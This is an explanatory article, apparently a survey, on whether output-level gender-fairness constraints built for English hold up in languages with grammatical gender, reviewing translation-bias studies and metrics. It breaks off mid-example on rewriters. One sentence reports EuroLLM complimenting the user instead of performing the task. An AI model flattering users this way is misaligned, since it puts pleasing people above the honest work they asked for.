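# Do Fairness Constraints on a Language Model's Output Work in Languages with Grammatical Gender?

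## How languages mark gender and how a model's output is constrained

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from very large collections of human writing and picks up patterns in that writing, including a tendency to make engineers men and nurses women. Researchers call this gender bias, and they have two broad ways of reducing it. They can train the model further, which changes its weights (the numbers that training sets), or they can leave the weights alone and apply an output-level constraint, which is a rule for what the model writes. Examples include a filter that replaces gendered words and an instruction in the prompt not to assume anyone's gender.

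Most of the work on such constraints has been in English. In their widely used survey of the methods, *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) restricted their search to English, apart from work on machine translation and multilingual models. Most studies of other languages measure bias without trying to reduce it. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, reviewed 106 papers published up to the end of 2024 and found that 74 of them tried no remedy. In the rest, the most common remedies were applied before the model was trained or used, often by erasing a "gender direction" from word vectors. There is therefore fairly little research on output-level constraints outside English.

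The gap matters for two reasons. First, most people who use these systems in Spanish, Hindi or Arabic have only the developers' hope that a fix made for English also works in their language. Second, testing whether it does helps show whether the model has a disposition, or stable tendency, to behave fairly. Fair behaviour across wordings, tasks and languages suggests such a disposition, while fair behaviour only in the language a rule was written for may be just the effect of that rule.

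### Grammatical gender

A language has grammatical gender if its nouns fall into classes and other words change form to match the noun's class. Linguists call this agreement. *Number of Genders*, a chapter by the linguist Greville Corbett in the World Atlas of Language Structures, illustrates it with three Russian sentences in which the verb changes with the class of the subject. The verb "lay" is *ležal* in "the magazine lay on the table", *ležala* when the subject is "the book", and *ležalo* when it is "the letter". Kanuri, a language of Nigeria, has separate words for "boy" and "girl", but no other word in the sentence changes with them, so Kanuri has no grammatical gender.

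In many languages, the gender of a noun for a thing has little to do with its meaning. Russian has a masculine word for "car" (*avtomobil'*), a feminine one (*mašina*) and a neuter word for "taxi" (*taksi*). Corbett, in *Systems of Gender Assignment*, found that 53 languages in the Atlas sample assign gender by meaning alone, while 59 use meaning together with the noun's form, such as its ending. No language in the sample relies on form alone. When meaning and form conflict in a word for a person, meaning usually determines the gender. The Russian *djadja*, "uncle", is declined like a typical feminine noun but is masculine. Software that guesses gender from endings will therefore misclassify some nouns for people, which are the nouns that matter most here.

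Of the 257 languages in Corbett's table, 145 have no gender system, 50 have two genders, 26 have three, 12 have four and 24 have five or more. Nigerian Fula has around twenty. Some systems, such as that of Eastern Ojibwa in Canada, sort nouns by whether they denote something animate rather than by sex. Masculine and feminine classes are the ones that cause problems for fairness constraints, so "gendered language" here means a language that has both, with or without a neuter, such as Spanish, German, Polish, Hebrew or Hindi. A genderless language, such as Turkish, Finnish, Basque or Persian, has no grammatical gender.

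English is hard to classify. Corbett counts it as having gender, but only because he treats the choice of *he* or *she* as a kind of agreement, and he notes that languages with gender only in their pronouns are rare. Others classify English as having no grammatical gender. Either way, it is not a "gendered language" as defined above, and a constraint designed in English has had to cover only a few pronouns and some nouns like *policeman* or *actress*.

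### The gender of the noun and the gender of the person

Referential gender is the gender of the person under discussion, as far as the text conveys it. It often, but not always, matches grammatical gender. The Italian noun *persona* ("person") is feminine for everyone, so *Marco è una persona stanca* ("Marco is a tired person") has a feminine article and adjective even though Marco is a man. A program that changed *stanca* to the masculine *stanco* to match Marco's gender would introduce a mistake. The German noun *Mädchen* ("girl") is neuter. Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues (2019), in *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions*, point out that German speakers may refer back to the girl with either the neuter *es* or the feminine *sie*, and that the feminine becomes more common as the distance from the noun grows.

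In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, a study of how software works out which words refer to the same person, Cao and Daumé (2019) also define lexical and social gender. Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in *mother* or *Mrs.*, whether or not the word refers to an actual person. Social gender is the set of expectations that people attach to roles. In their example, many English speakers will infer from "My cousin is a librarian" that the cousin is a woman, although neither noun indicates gender.

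Most of the bias enters through that inference. An English writer can assume a gender without revealing it, since "my cousin is a librarian" reads the same either way. A Spanish writer has to choose *mi primo* or *mi prima* before reaching the profession. When the context doesn't settle the gender, a language model chooses based on the regularities it absorbed in training.

Spanish speakers traditionally avoid specifying gender by using the masculine for people in general, but this works imperfectly. Gygax and colleagues describe French experiments in which participants had trouble accepting that a person introduced as, for instance, a sister could belong to a group of *musiciens*, "musicians" in the masculine, even when the experimenters explicitly asked them to read the masculine as covering everybody. A text full of such masculines is grammatically correct but still leaves readers picturing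 men. A model's masculine default, its tendency to choose masculine forms when the text indicates no gender, therefore cannot simply be treated as neutral.

### Where gender shows in a sentence

The English sentence "The new lawyer is tired" doesn't indicate the lawyer's gender. In Spanish, it is *El nuevo abogado está cansado* for a man and *La nueva abogada está cansada* for a woman. The article, the noun and both adjectives change. These four words have two forms each, which makes sixteen combinations, but only two of them agree in gender throughout.

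Gendered languages vary in how many words change with a person's gender. In German, "The new lawyer is tired" is *Der neue Anwalt ist müde* for a man and *Die neue Anwältin ist müde* for a woman. Only the article and the noun change, because both adjectives happen to have the same form in the two sentences. Gygax and colleagues sort languages into five types, which differ in whether and how they mark the lawyer's gender.

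| Type | Examples | Where a person's gender shows | "The new lawyer is tired" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical gender | Spanish, French, German, Czech | Nouns and the words that agree with them | Spanish: *El nuevo abogado está cansado* / *La nueva abogada está cansada* |
| Grammatical and natural gender combined | Dutch, Norwegian | Pronouns and some nouns | Dutch: *De nieuwe advocaat is moe* |
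| Natural gender | English | Pronouns and a few nouns | The new lawyer is tired |
| Genderless with a few traces | Basque, Oriya | A few suffixes, adjectives or verb forms | Basque: *Abokatu berria nekatuta dago* |
| Genderless | Turkish, Finnish | Words such as "woman" or "father" | Turkish: *Yeni avukat yorgun* |

*Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?* uses a simpler scheme with just three types: grammatical gender, natural gender and genderless. The finer scheme is more useful here because it separates having grammatical gender from being forced to reveal a person's gender. Dutch nouns have grammatical gender, but the Dutch word for "lawyer" reveals no more about a person's gender than the English one does. Anyone who claims that grammatical gender causes a constraint to fail therefore needs to specify which property they mean. Text in the languages in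 the table's bottom row can still be unfair. A Turkish text, for example, can specify *erkek*, "male", or attach stereotypes to people by describing what they do.

The lawyer is someone the text is about, but many languages also mark the gender of the person speaking. Moryossef, Aharoni and Goldberg (2019), in *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation*, give the sentence "I love language", which has two Hebrew translations because the Hebrew verb takes a masculine or a feminine form to match its subject. They collected similar sentences from native speakers of ten languages, and which word carries the marking varies by language. Russian past-tense verbs agree in gender, so for "I wrote" a man says *napisal* and a woman says *napisala*. The Spanish for "I wrote" is the same for both, but a man who is delighted is *encantado* and a woman is *encantada*.

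Grammar can also mark the gender of the person addressed. "I love you" in Arabic is *uḥibbuka* to a man and *uḥibbuki* to a woman. *The User-Aware Arabic Gender Rewriter* (2022) describes a tool that takes a sentence and returns up to four versions, one for each combination of a masculine or feminine speaker with a masculine or feminine listener. If a passage involves *n* people of unstated gender and the grammar marks the gender of each, there are 2ⁿ combinations of masculine and feminine forms, or eight for three people.

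Pronouns are a poor guide to how a language marks gender. Siewierska's *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns* covers 378 languages, of which 254 have no gender distinctions in their pronouns. In 61, including English, only the third person singular marks gender, and in only 18 does the distinction extend from the third person to "I", "we" or "you". A constraint that checks only pronouns would miss the speaker's gender in the French *je suis fort* or *je suis forte*, "I am strong", because the adjective marks it and *je* is the same for everyone.

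Writers can sometimes avoid the choice by using gender-neutral wording, which is accepted phrasing that does not convey a person's gender. A Spanish writer can refer to a group of lawyers as *el equipo jurídico*, "the legal team", but no equally natural phrase is readily available for one tired lawyer. Some writers use new inclusive forms, such as the German *Anwält\*in* with its gender star, though acceptance of these varies considerably.

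### How a model writes the sentence

A language model does not plan the Spanish sentence and then fill in the genders. It works through the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything written so far, and the program picks one. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the steps:

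P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model translating the lawyer sentence gives *El* a probability of 0.8 and *La* 0.2 (the numbers are invented). After *El*, a model fluent in Spanish puts nearly all its probability on *nuevo* over *nueva*, then on *abogado* over *abogada*, then on *cansado*. The article therefore determines the gender before the word for "lawyer" appears, and about 80 per cent of the translations will be masculine. In English, the same model would write "The new lawyer is tired" and would choose between gendered words only if it began a second sentence with *He* or *She*.

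*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods used while a model generates text, distinguishes methods that operate on single generation steps from those that operate on partial or whole texts. The distinction matters for gender because agreement links words generated at different steps.

### Five places to put a constraint

The survey by Gallegos and colleagues groups remedies for bias by stage: before training or use, during training, during generation, and after generation. Prompts are hard to place in such schemes. The survey defines its earliest stage as changing the model's inputs, while *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) groups careful prompt design with changes to word probabilities. For comparing languages, it is easier to classify constraints by what they change, which gives four kinds of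 output-level constraint, with training as the contrast.

A filter or rewriter searches finished text for unwanted words and blocks, deletes or replaces them. It needs no access to the model, so it works with commercial systems that reveal only their output. In English, turning "He went home" into "They went home" takes one substitution, though changing "He is" to "They are" means changing the verb too. In Spanish, replacing *abogado* with *abogada* requires the rewriter to find and change three other words. The method also has drawbacks in any language. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, mentions a marked delay before the user sees an answer and errors from whatever outside source the correction relies on.

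A constraint can also act earlier, by altering the word probabilities. The usual method adds a number b(w) to the model's score for each word w, so that the new probability is proportional to P(w) × e^b(w). A positive b makes the word likelier, and a very large negative b bans it. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not give. It can also break grammatical agreement. The invented model described earlier writes *El* 80 per cent of the time. If a constraint makes *abogado* and *abogada* equally likely whenever either could come next, half of the sentences that begin *El nuevo* continue with *abogada*, and half of those that begin *La nueva* continue with *abogado*. The article and noun then disagree in 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or half, of all the output. Making *El* and *La* equally likely would avoid the mismatch in this sentence, but the same articles also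 introduce nouns for things such as buildings, tables and ideas, whose genders are fixed.

Choosing among complete outputs avoids the problem of single steps. The program produces a list of candidates for the same input and selects one by some measure of fairness. The model wrote each candidate as a whole, so the words in it already agree with each other. But the program can only choose from what is on the list, and if the model strongly favours masculine forms, every candidate may make the lawyer masculine. Gallegos and colleagues describe how Saunders, Sallis and Byrne address this by finding the most probable output, then searching again specifically for versions of it with different genders.

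An instruction in the prompt is the easiest constraint to apply and the least precise. "Do not assume anyone's gender" becomes part of the text the model conditions on, so it may shift the probability of every later word, including those that agree in gender. But it doesn't specify which words should change or into what. The model has to infer how to avoid assuming a gender in Spanish, and the instruction may give little help, especially if its author had English in mind.

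Training, by contrast, changes the weights. A method by Qian and colleagues, which Gallegos and colleagues set out, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

R = λ × (1/K) × Σ | log ( P(aₖ) / P(bₖ) ) |

Here aₖ and bₖ are the two members of the k-th of K word pairs, such as *he* and *she*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the members of every pair are equally probable. Training of this kind takes a lot of computation, needs full access to the model, and may make the model lose some of what it learned before, but no rule has to run when the model writes. Because the model uses the changed weights in every language, training could in principle alter a disposition where a filter could not. Whether it does has to be tested, since a penalty on *he* and *she* is defined on English words.

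### When a constraint survives

A constraint that works in English survives in another language if it passes three tests there.

The text has to stay grammatical and accurate. *El nuevo abogada* is ungrammatical. Accuracy depends on referential gender. If the source reads "Ana, the new lawyer, is tired" and the context shows that Ana is a woman, *abogada* is the right word, and a constraint that replaces it for balance misgenders her. Cao and Daumé stress that wrongly gendered references harm transgender people and others. Fluency alone is too weak a standard, because *El nuevo abogado está cansado* is fluent but gets Ana's gender wrong.

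Bias also has to fall about as much as it does in English. Researchers often express bias as a gap between groups. Gallegos and colleagues define group fairness as the condition |M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε, where M is some measured outcome, G and G′ are two groups, and ε is the largest tolerated gap. Suppose a constraint reduces the gap between masculine and feminine references to lawyers of unstated gender from 40 points to 10 in English and from 60 to 45 in Spanish. It removes three quarters of the English gap but only one quarter of the Spanish gap, so it fails the comparison with English even though the Spanish output improves.

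Comparing bias across languages is harder in practice because the tests are often English too. Many tests compare how a model treats two sentences that differ only in gender. Gamboa and colleagues show how such pairs can stop working when translated. "He was timid" and "She was timid" both become *Hän oli arka* in Finnish, so there is nothing to compare. "Women talk a lot" and "Men talk a lot" may become *Les femmes sont bavardes* and *Les hommes sont bavards* in French, where half the words differ and the comparison is no longer sound. The French researchers who met this problem used a verb phrase instead, *parlent à tort et à travers*, which is the same for both genders. A difference in measured bias between two languages can therefore come from the test, so studies that built or checked their material in each language are more trustworthy.

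Finally, the bias must not reappear elsewhere in the text. A rewriter might change the sentence about the tired lawyer to *La persona recién contratada está cansada*, "The newly hired person is tired", which is neutral despite its feminine forms but omits the profession. If the next sentence begins *Él no ha dormido*, "He has not slept", the text is gendered again. Bias can also return without gendered grammar. Gallegos and colleagues note that a model restricted by a list of banned words can still produce biased output from words that are each harmless, for instance by giving one lawyer a courtroom victory and another a nice smile. Checking for bias therefore requires reading more than the words the constraint targets.

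## What models write when grammar demands a gender and the text gives none

Most of the evidence on how models choose a gender comes from translation out of English, because comparing the translation with the source shows what the model added. If the English leaves a person's gender open and the Italian is masculine nine times in ten, the model chose the masculine. A fairness constraint on the output in a gendered language has to work against that tendency, so it matters how strong the tendency is and whether it also affects models that translate well when the gender is clear.

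### The WinoMT test

Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer built the WinoMT test in 2019, and much of the later work uses it. Each of its 3,888 English sentences has people named by occupation and a pronoun that refers to one of them. In "The developer visited the hairdresser because she needed to cut her hair", the pronoun refers to the developer, so a correct Italian translation uses a feminine form for "developer". The pronoun fits the job's stereotype in one subset of 1,584 sentences (a housekeeper who is *she*) and contradicts it in another of the same size (a housekeeper who is *he*). Software finds the translated occupation and checks whether its gender matches the pronoun's.

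The resulting accuracy can mislead, because a program that made everyone masculine would be right in every sentence with *he*, about half of the total, while ignoring the pronouns. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in Llama2, a general-purpose model from 2023. In Italian, it chose the right gender for 80.8 per cent of the men and 23.3 per cent of the women, and for 9.9 per cent of the women in jobs stereotyped as male.

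### Following a cue and having a default

Manna and colleagues therefore score sentences in pairs that differ only in *he* and *she*. The model gets credit only when both translations are right:

Minimal Pair Accuracy = (pairs with a masculine translation for *he* and a feminine one for *she*) / (all pairs)

A model that always writes the masculine scores zero. So does one that always follows the stereotype, because it gets exactly one sentence of each pair right. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

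One pair begins "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper" and continues with either "because he helped clean the room" or "because she helped clean the room". When the researchers gave both sentences to ChatGPT in July 2026, it wrote the feminine *la governante* each time. Ordinary accuracy would be one out of two, but the pair counts as failed. The Italian for the *he* sentence also leaves out the pronoun, as Italian usually does, so a reader would not learn that the housekeeper is a man and might think the cook did the cleaning. This pair is hard because the masculine *il governante* normally means a ruler, so a translator would need another word. A pair about a librarian is easier because *il bibliotecario* and *la bibliotecaria* are both ordinary Italian.

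The second measure takes the cue away. The researchers rewrote the sentences with *they*, as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair", so that nothing indicates whether the developer is a man or a woman. Neither gender is then an error, and Prior Bias is simply the split between them:

Masculine share = M / (M + F)

Here M and F are the numbers of masculine and feminine translations, and a model with no preference would score 50 per cent. The measure leaves out translations in which the software detects no gender, so neutral wording does not count in a model's favour.

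In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026), Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues then applied both measures to 1,582 pairs in four target languages. They tested two general-purpose models, Llama2 and Gemma2 (2024), and three models that developers had made from them by further training on translation. All five are small, with 7 or 9 billion weights, though the three translation models perform about as well as leading commercial systems on standard translation tests. Each cell below gives Minimal Pair Accuracy, then the masculine share without a cue, both in per cent.

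| Model | Italian | Spanish | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 12.9 / 85.8 | 16.4 / 85.6 | 15.5 / 81.4 | 20.4 / 87.3 |
| TowerInstruct (from Llama2) | 33.3 / 76.3 | 43.6 / 77.7 | 37.9 / 73.3 | 46.5 / 77.2 |
| Gemma2 | 10.2 / 85.7 | 20.4 / 87.4 | 10.4 / 83.7 | 23.9 / 86.1 |
| GemmaX2 (from Gemma2) | 43.2 / 78.1 | 72.2 / 73.4 | 55.8 / 73.0 | 68.1 / 69.1 |
| TowerPlus (from Gemma2) | 64.3 / 89.1 | 87.0 / 92.8 | 70.5 / 90.6 | 79.9 / 89.4 |

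In every language, TowerPlus is the best of the five models at following a cue and also has the strongest masculine default. GemmaX2 comes from the same base model, and its training also made it much better at the pairs but reduced the masculine share. In the earlier Italian study, cue-following improved and the masculine default weakened together in TowerInstruct, the only model included with this kind of instruction training. The TowerPlus results show that such training does not always do both.

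A model can get better at using gender cues without changing which gender it prefers when there is no cue, because the two depend on different quantities. Suppose that, without a cue, a model prefers the masculine by odds of 9 to 1 (the numbers are invented). If the word *she* multiplies the odds of the feminine by 3, the masculine still leads by 3 to 1 and the model usually gets the woman's gender wrong. If *she* multiplies them by 81, the feminine leads by 9 to 1. Training that raises the multiplier from 3 to 81 will greatly improve Minimal Pair Accuracy, but the model will still prefer the masculine by 9 to 1 when the text contains no cue.

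On this account, *she* has more to outweigh than *he* does, because the default is masculine. When the researchers switched off a few of the models' components, many feminine translations became masculine but few masculine ones became feminine, which fits this account. Stereotypes add to the imbalance. In Italian, three quarters of the pairs that Llama2 resolved were about jobs held mostly by women. For a mechanic, the stereotype and the default both favour the masculine, and in the earlier study Llama2 never produced the feminine *la meccanica*.

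Testing a constraint only on sentences with *he* and *she* could therefore make it look unnecessary for a model like TowerPlus, even though the model chooses the masculine nine times out of ten when the text gives no cue to gender.

### Ambiguity outside the test templates

WinoMT sentences follow a few templates, and people rarely talk like that. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *ConGA*, checked natural English sentences in which a linguist had labelled each person's gender by hand. Of the 1,559 labelled mentions in the English, 909 gave no indication of gender, including uses of *I* and *you*. When TowerInstruct's Italian translation gave such a person a gender, it was masculine 215 times and feminine 35 times, or 86 per cent masculine. For mBART, a translation model from 2020, the counts were 221 and 29, or 88 per cent masculine. The masculine default is therefore not a product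 of the templates.

Mistakes about people whose gender was clear were much rarer, but they also skewed masculine. TowerInstruct translated eight feminine references as masculine and no masculine references as feminine. It also sometimes used both genders for the same person. In "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice", it translated "dry" with the feminine *asciutta* and "nice" with the masculine *bravo*.

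Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, tested widely used translation systems in several target languages. They wrote 510 sentences about 30 occupations, such as "The assistant finished the work", and added an adjective to most of them. Ten of the occupations are mainly female in US labour statistics, ten are mainly male and ten are mixed. In February and March 2025 they ran the sentences through DeepL, Google Translate, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and the smaller EuroLLM 9B, and labelled the translations by hand.

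In sentences without *their*, an average of 73.5 per cent of the Spanish translations were masculine, 72.25 per cent of the Greek and 67.25 per cent of the German. GPT-4o had the highest masculine share, reaching 80 per cent in Spanish. These averages are lower than the TowerPlus figures, but that doesn't mean the systems are fairer. For the male and mixed occupations in these three languages, 87 to 93 per cent of translations were masculine, and most of the rest were errors. Nearly all the feminine forms were for jobs such as receptionist and housekeeper. Adjectives had only a small effect, with "pleasant" or "shy" making a masculine translation less likely for someone in a mainly female job. A constraint judged by the overall masculine share could therefore appear to succeed just by increasing the feminine forms for jobs already associated with women.

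In Dutch, by contrast, between 60 and 75 per cent of the translations were neutral, because most Dutch job titles have no feminine equivalent and some feminine forms have another meaning. *Boerin*, the feminine of *boer* ("farmer"), usually suggests a farmer's wife. The figure depends partly on how the nouns are labelled. Hackenbuchner and colleagues counted a noun as neutral if the main Dutch dictionary lists it for any gender. When they asked GPT-4o to label the same translations, it labelled most of them masculine.

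The 30 sentences with *their* suggest that the Dutch translations were neutral because of the nouns, not the systems. A translation of "The assistant finished their work" is likely to include a possessive, which can be gendered or neutral. In Dutch, DeepL made the person masculine in 70 per cent of these sentences and Google Translate in 73 per cent, often by writing *zijn werk*, "his work". Only GPT-4o's translations were mostly neutral, at 70 per cent. In Greek, German and Spanish, no system produced neutral translations for more than 7 per cent of the *their* sentences. DeepL and Google Translate sometimes treated the pronoun as plural and translated "firefighter" as "firefighters".

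A model that defaults to the masculine may still be able to produce other forms. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for every possible gender alternative, 50 per cent of its Greek versions were feminine and 47 per cent masculine. In Spanish, 39 per cent were feminine and 43 per cent masculine. In German, feminine and masculine versions were equally common and 16 per cent were neutral, whereas almost none of the Greek versions were neutral. The test covered only 30 sentences, and someone would still have to choose among the alternatives. EuroLLM couldn't do the task. Its responses complimented the user on raising the subject, then gave mostly unusable translations.

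All these systems are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, but *HALF* (2025) tested some models in between. It reports bias scores from the WinoMT set-up in seven languages, where lower scores are fairer. Claude 4 scored between 0.194 and 0.237, GPT-4.1 between 0.224 and 0.272, and open models often scored two to three times as high as the best closed ones. Closed models are thus less biased on this test, but WinoMT sentences contain a gender cue, so the scores don't measure what the same models do without one. Without a cue, all the systems in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) preferred masculine forms when translating gender-neutral Basque job titles into Spanish and French.

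### How rarely translations become neutral

Translators can sometimes find gender-neutral wording easily. The Spanish *fuerte*, "strong", has the same form for everyone, and "muscular" can become "having muscles". In *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025) tested whether translation systems use such options when needed. They examined translations into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic by 21 systems from a 2024 translation competition, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5.

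Their method rests on small changes to the English. In "You're stubborn," I said to him, the adjective describes a man. If *you're* becomes *I'm*, it describes the speaker, whose gender is unknown. The researchers compare how often the translated adjective is neutral in the two conditions:

Neutral response = N(ambiguous) − N(known)

N is the share of neutral translations. The subtraction is necessary because many neutral translations are accidental. Even when the gender was known, 39 per cent of the Spanish adjectives had a neutral translation, as did 19 per cent in Czech and Icelandic, mainly because some adjectives have only one form. A system that outputs many such words may look inclusive without responding to ambiguity.

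When the ambiguity came from *I* or *you*, no system's share of neutral translations changed by more than three percentage points. Singular *they*, a more deliberate signal, raised that share in five combinations of system and language. The largest rise was for Claude 3.5 in Icelandic, from 22 to 40 per cent. Claude did this by adding alternative endings to the adjective, which cover only the masculine and the feminine. The other four rises were of seven or eight points, and none of the five was in Spanish.

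Most systems used more masculine forms when the speaker's gender was ambiguous. In Icelandic, IOL-Research went from 46 to 65 per cent masculine. GPT-4 in Icelandic was among the exceptions, falling from 41 to 34 per cent masculine and using more feminine forms. The share of neutral forms stayed flat there too.

A further test with adverbs helps explain why. The researchers took sentences in which an unidentified *I* speaks and added an adverb with a gender stereotype, such as "gently" or "brusquely". Claude 3.5, translating into Czech, made the speaker masculine in 64 per cent of cases without an adverb, 78 per cent with a stereotypically male one and 48 per cent with a stereotypically female one. The share of neutral translations stayed at 16 or 17 per cent. Dawkins and colleagues infer that systems select an adjective before selecting its gender. If they are right, a constraint that acts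 only on the ending comes too late for the model to use a synonym that avoids the choice of gender.

The conditions were easy because the sentences are short, the measure covers only adjectives, and the researchers would not expect a human translator to struggle to find neutral options. Neutral grammar also doesn't rule out bias in word choice, which the measure cannot detect. The researchers saw "thick" translated as "dumb" for men and "fat" for women, and such a pair could be biased even if each word had the same form for every gender.

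### Inclusive forms in French

New inclusive forms are another way to avoid choosing between masculine and feminine. For *FairTranslate*, Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025) built 2,418 English–French sentence pairs about 62 occupations, with every sentence in masculine, feminine and inclusive versions. In their inclusive French, "this dietitian" is *ce.tte diététicien.ne*, and singular *they* is *iel*, a blend of *il* and *elle*. Their scoring can also accept other spellings, since French has no agreed standard for these forms.

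The researchers tested four open models from 2023 and 2024: Gemma2-2B, Mistral-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.3-70B. When simply asked to translate, the models used inclusive forms in between zero and five of the 806 sentences that called for them. The researchers then added an instruction describing the model as "without gender bias and LGBTQA+ friendly", a list of French inclusive forms, or both. The best result was 86 sentences, from Llama3.3-70B with both additions.

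That is under 11 per cent, but the denominator includes sentences with no cue in English, which make up five of the thirteen inclusive sentences for each occupation. "An engineer works at an industrial site" has three reference translations, and nothing indicates which one the model should produce. Removing those sentences leaves 496 with a cue, so the rate is at most 17 per cent. The wording of the prompt may also have held the models back. It told them to use inclusive forms only on explicit request, because otherwise mentioning such forms led them to put every sentence in the neutral. The researchers could not find an instruction that made the models use the forms when the English called for them and not otherwise.

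Besides struggling with unfamiliar French forms, models can also misread the English. Gemma2-2B used a French plural in most of the 246 sentences with singular *they*, and in nearly half even with the added instructions. Some of the English sentences permit a plural reading, but Jourdan and colleagues say that most don't. In those cases the model has misunderstood the English, which rules about French endings can't fix. With Mistral-7B and Llama3.3-70B, the instructions also reduced the share of feminine job titles, so attempts to include more people made women less visible.

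Results for German pronouns are similar. In *GRUFF* (2026), models matched ordinary masculine and feminine pronouns to their nouns almost perfectly. They never produced new gender-neutral pronouns such as *xier* on their own, but could repeat one after the text had introduced it.

### Whether the model is unsure

A single translation doesn't show how probable the other gender was. If *el* has a probability of 0.55 and *la* 0.45, a program that always picks the more probable word will write the masculine every time. A masculine default can therefore reflect either a small difference in probability or near-certainty, and a constraint that adjusts probabilities can change the output far more easily when the difference is small.

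Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, drew 128 translations of each sentence at random from the model's probabilities and measured how much they varied. The basic quantity is entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the different outcomes, each with probability p. If the only outcomes are a masculine and a feminine translation, H is zero when every sample is masculine and highest when the samples divide evenly. The researchers' main version also accounts for how similar the translations are in meaning, so it can detect gender in verbs and adjectives as well as in the noun. They reason that H should be higher for a WinoMT sentence with *they* than for the same sentence with *he* or *she*, because *they* doesn't specify the person's gender.

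They tested OPUS-MT and M2M100, dedicated translation models from 2020 and 2021. In Spanish and French, both models had higher entropy for clear sentences than for ambiguous ones, the opposite of what they should have. OPUS-MT's entropy was 1.23 for clear sentences and 1.12 for ambiguous ones in Spanish, and 1.79 and 1.43 in French. Its entropy rose with ambiguity in Ukrainian, from 1.96 to 2.16, and in Russian, from 1.56 to 1.68. Yet the Spanish and French versions translate better, and they choose the right gender in 64 to 68 per cent of clear sentences, against 45 to 49 per cent for the other two. As with TowerPlus, doing well on sentences with a gender cue did not bring suitable behaviour on sentences without one. The models are old, but the result is useful because a different method points to the same separation between the two abilities.

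One of their examples concerns a mechanic who calls to report a finished repair. When OPUS-MT translated the sentence into Spanish, the mechanic was masculine in every sample if the pronoun was *he*, feminine in 43 of 128 samples if it was *she*, and masculine in every sample if it was *they*. The gender thus varied across samples when the pronoun identified the mechanic as a woman, but not when it left the gender open. A constraint can do very little about a default this firm, because none of the 128 samples for *they* was feminine.

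Equal probabilities would not fully solve the problem either. A model that picked each unknown mechanic's gender at random, with even odds, would have no masculine default, but it would still assign the wrong gender to many individuals. Staliūnaitė and colleagues prefer that a system ask for clarification or offer several translations, and they treat even odds as a sign that the model has detected the ambiguity.

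They also tried a debiasing method that removes gender associations from the model's internal representation of job titles. Its effects differed between the clear sentence, with *she*, and the ambiguous one, with *they*. In Spanish, the number of *she* samples with a feminine mechanic rose from 43 to 55, but all 128 *they* samples stayed masculine. In Ukrainian, the number of feminine *she* samples rose from 72 to all 128, but all the *they* samples also became feminine, so the method had replaced a masculine default with a feminine one.

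## Filters and rewriters that find and replace gendered words

A filter or rewriter corrects text after the model has written it, without changing the model's masculine default. The program must detect the wording that gives a person a gender, replace it, and fix any errors the replacement causes in the rest of the sentence. All three steps are difficult in languages with grammatical gender, whereas in English the first is quick and the third is mostly unnecessary.

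### Word lists in English

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), a study of chatbots in professional roles, contains a typical word list. It has 17 masculine terms, such as *he*, *husband* and *sir*, and 18 feminine ones. A program searches for them as whole words and labels each response masculine, feminine, both or neither. "Neither" means only that no listed word appeared. The researchers warn that the program can't tell whom a word describes, so *her* might refer to a client or come from a quotation.

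The list is crude and omits nouns such as *policeman* and *actress*, but it includes every English personal pronoun that marks gender. Adding nouns could cover much of the rest. Replacements are also easy to find. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian* that English generally has established neutral alternatives, such as *they* for *he* and *police officer* for *policeman*.

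### Which gendered words are about people

In Italian or Spanish, a list of gendered words would include most of the dictionary, because nouns for things also have a gender. Rescigno and colleagues exclude these nouns when measuring bias. A detector has to exclude them too, which requires identifying what each word refers to.

*GFG*, a challenge for Italian language models (Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024), counts an expression only if its gender is linked to a human referent, and distinguishes three cases. A writer may use one gender for a mixed group (*i cittadini*, "the citizens"), use it for an unknown person (*il candidato*, "the candidate"), or give a known person the wrong one (*il professore ordinario Maria Rossi*). Five annotators read 2,170 texts from the University of Brescia's administration and marked 4,311 such expressions in 1,215 of them. Only 31 gave a known person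 the wrong gender. A filter that looked only for conflicts between a person's name and the grammar would therefore miss more than 99 per cent of these expressions.

The annotators' corrections show why a detector can't rely on word endings. They replaced *gli iscritti* ("those enrolled") with *le persone iscritte* ("the enrolled people"). All three words in the replacement are grammatically feminine, but the phrase is neutral because *persona* is feminine whatever the person's gender. For 95 of the 1,215 texts, the annotators proposed no replacement that used established neutral wording.

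### The lawyer sentence, filtered and rewritten

A model might translate "The new lawyer is tired and works in the small office" as *El nuevo abogado está cansado y trabaja en el despacho pequeño* when nothing indicates the lawyer's gender. A naive filter that only replaces words on a list of job titles would change *abogado* to *abogada* and produce the ungrammatical *El nuevo abogada está cansado*.

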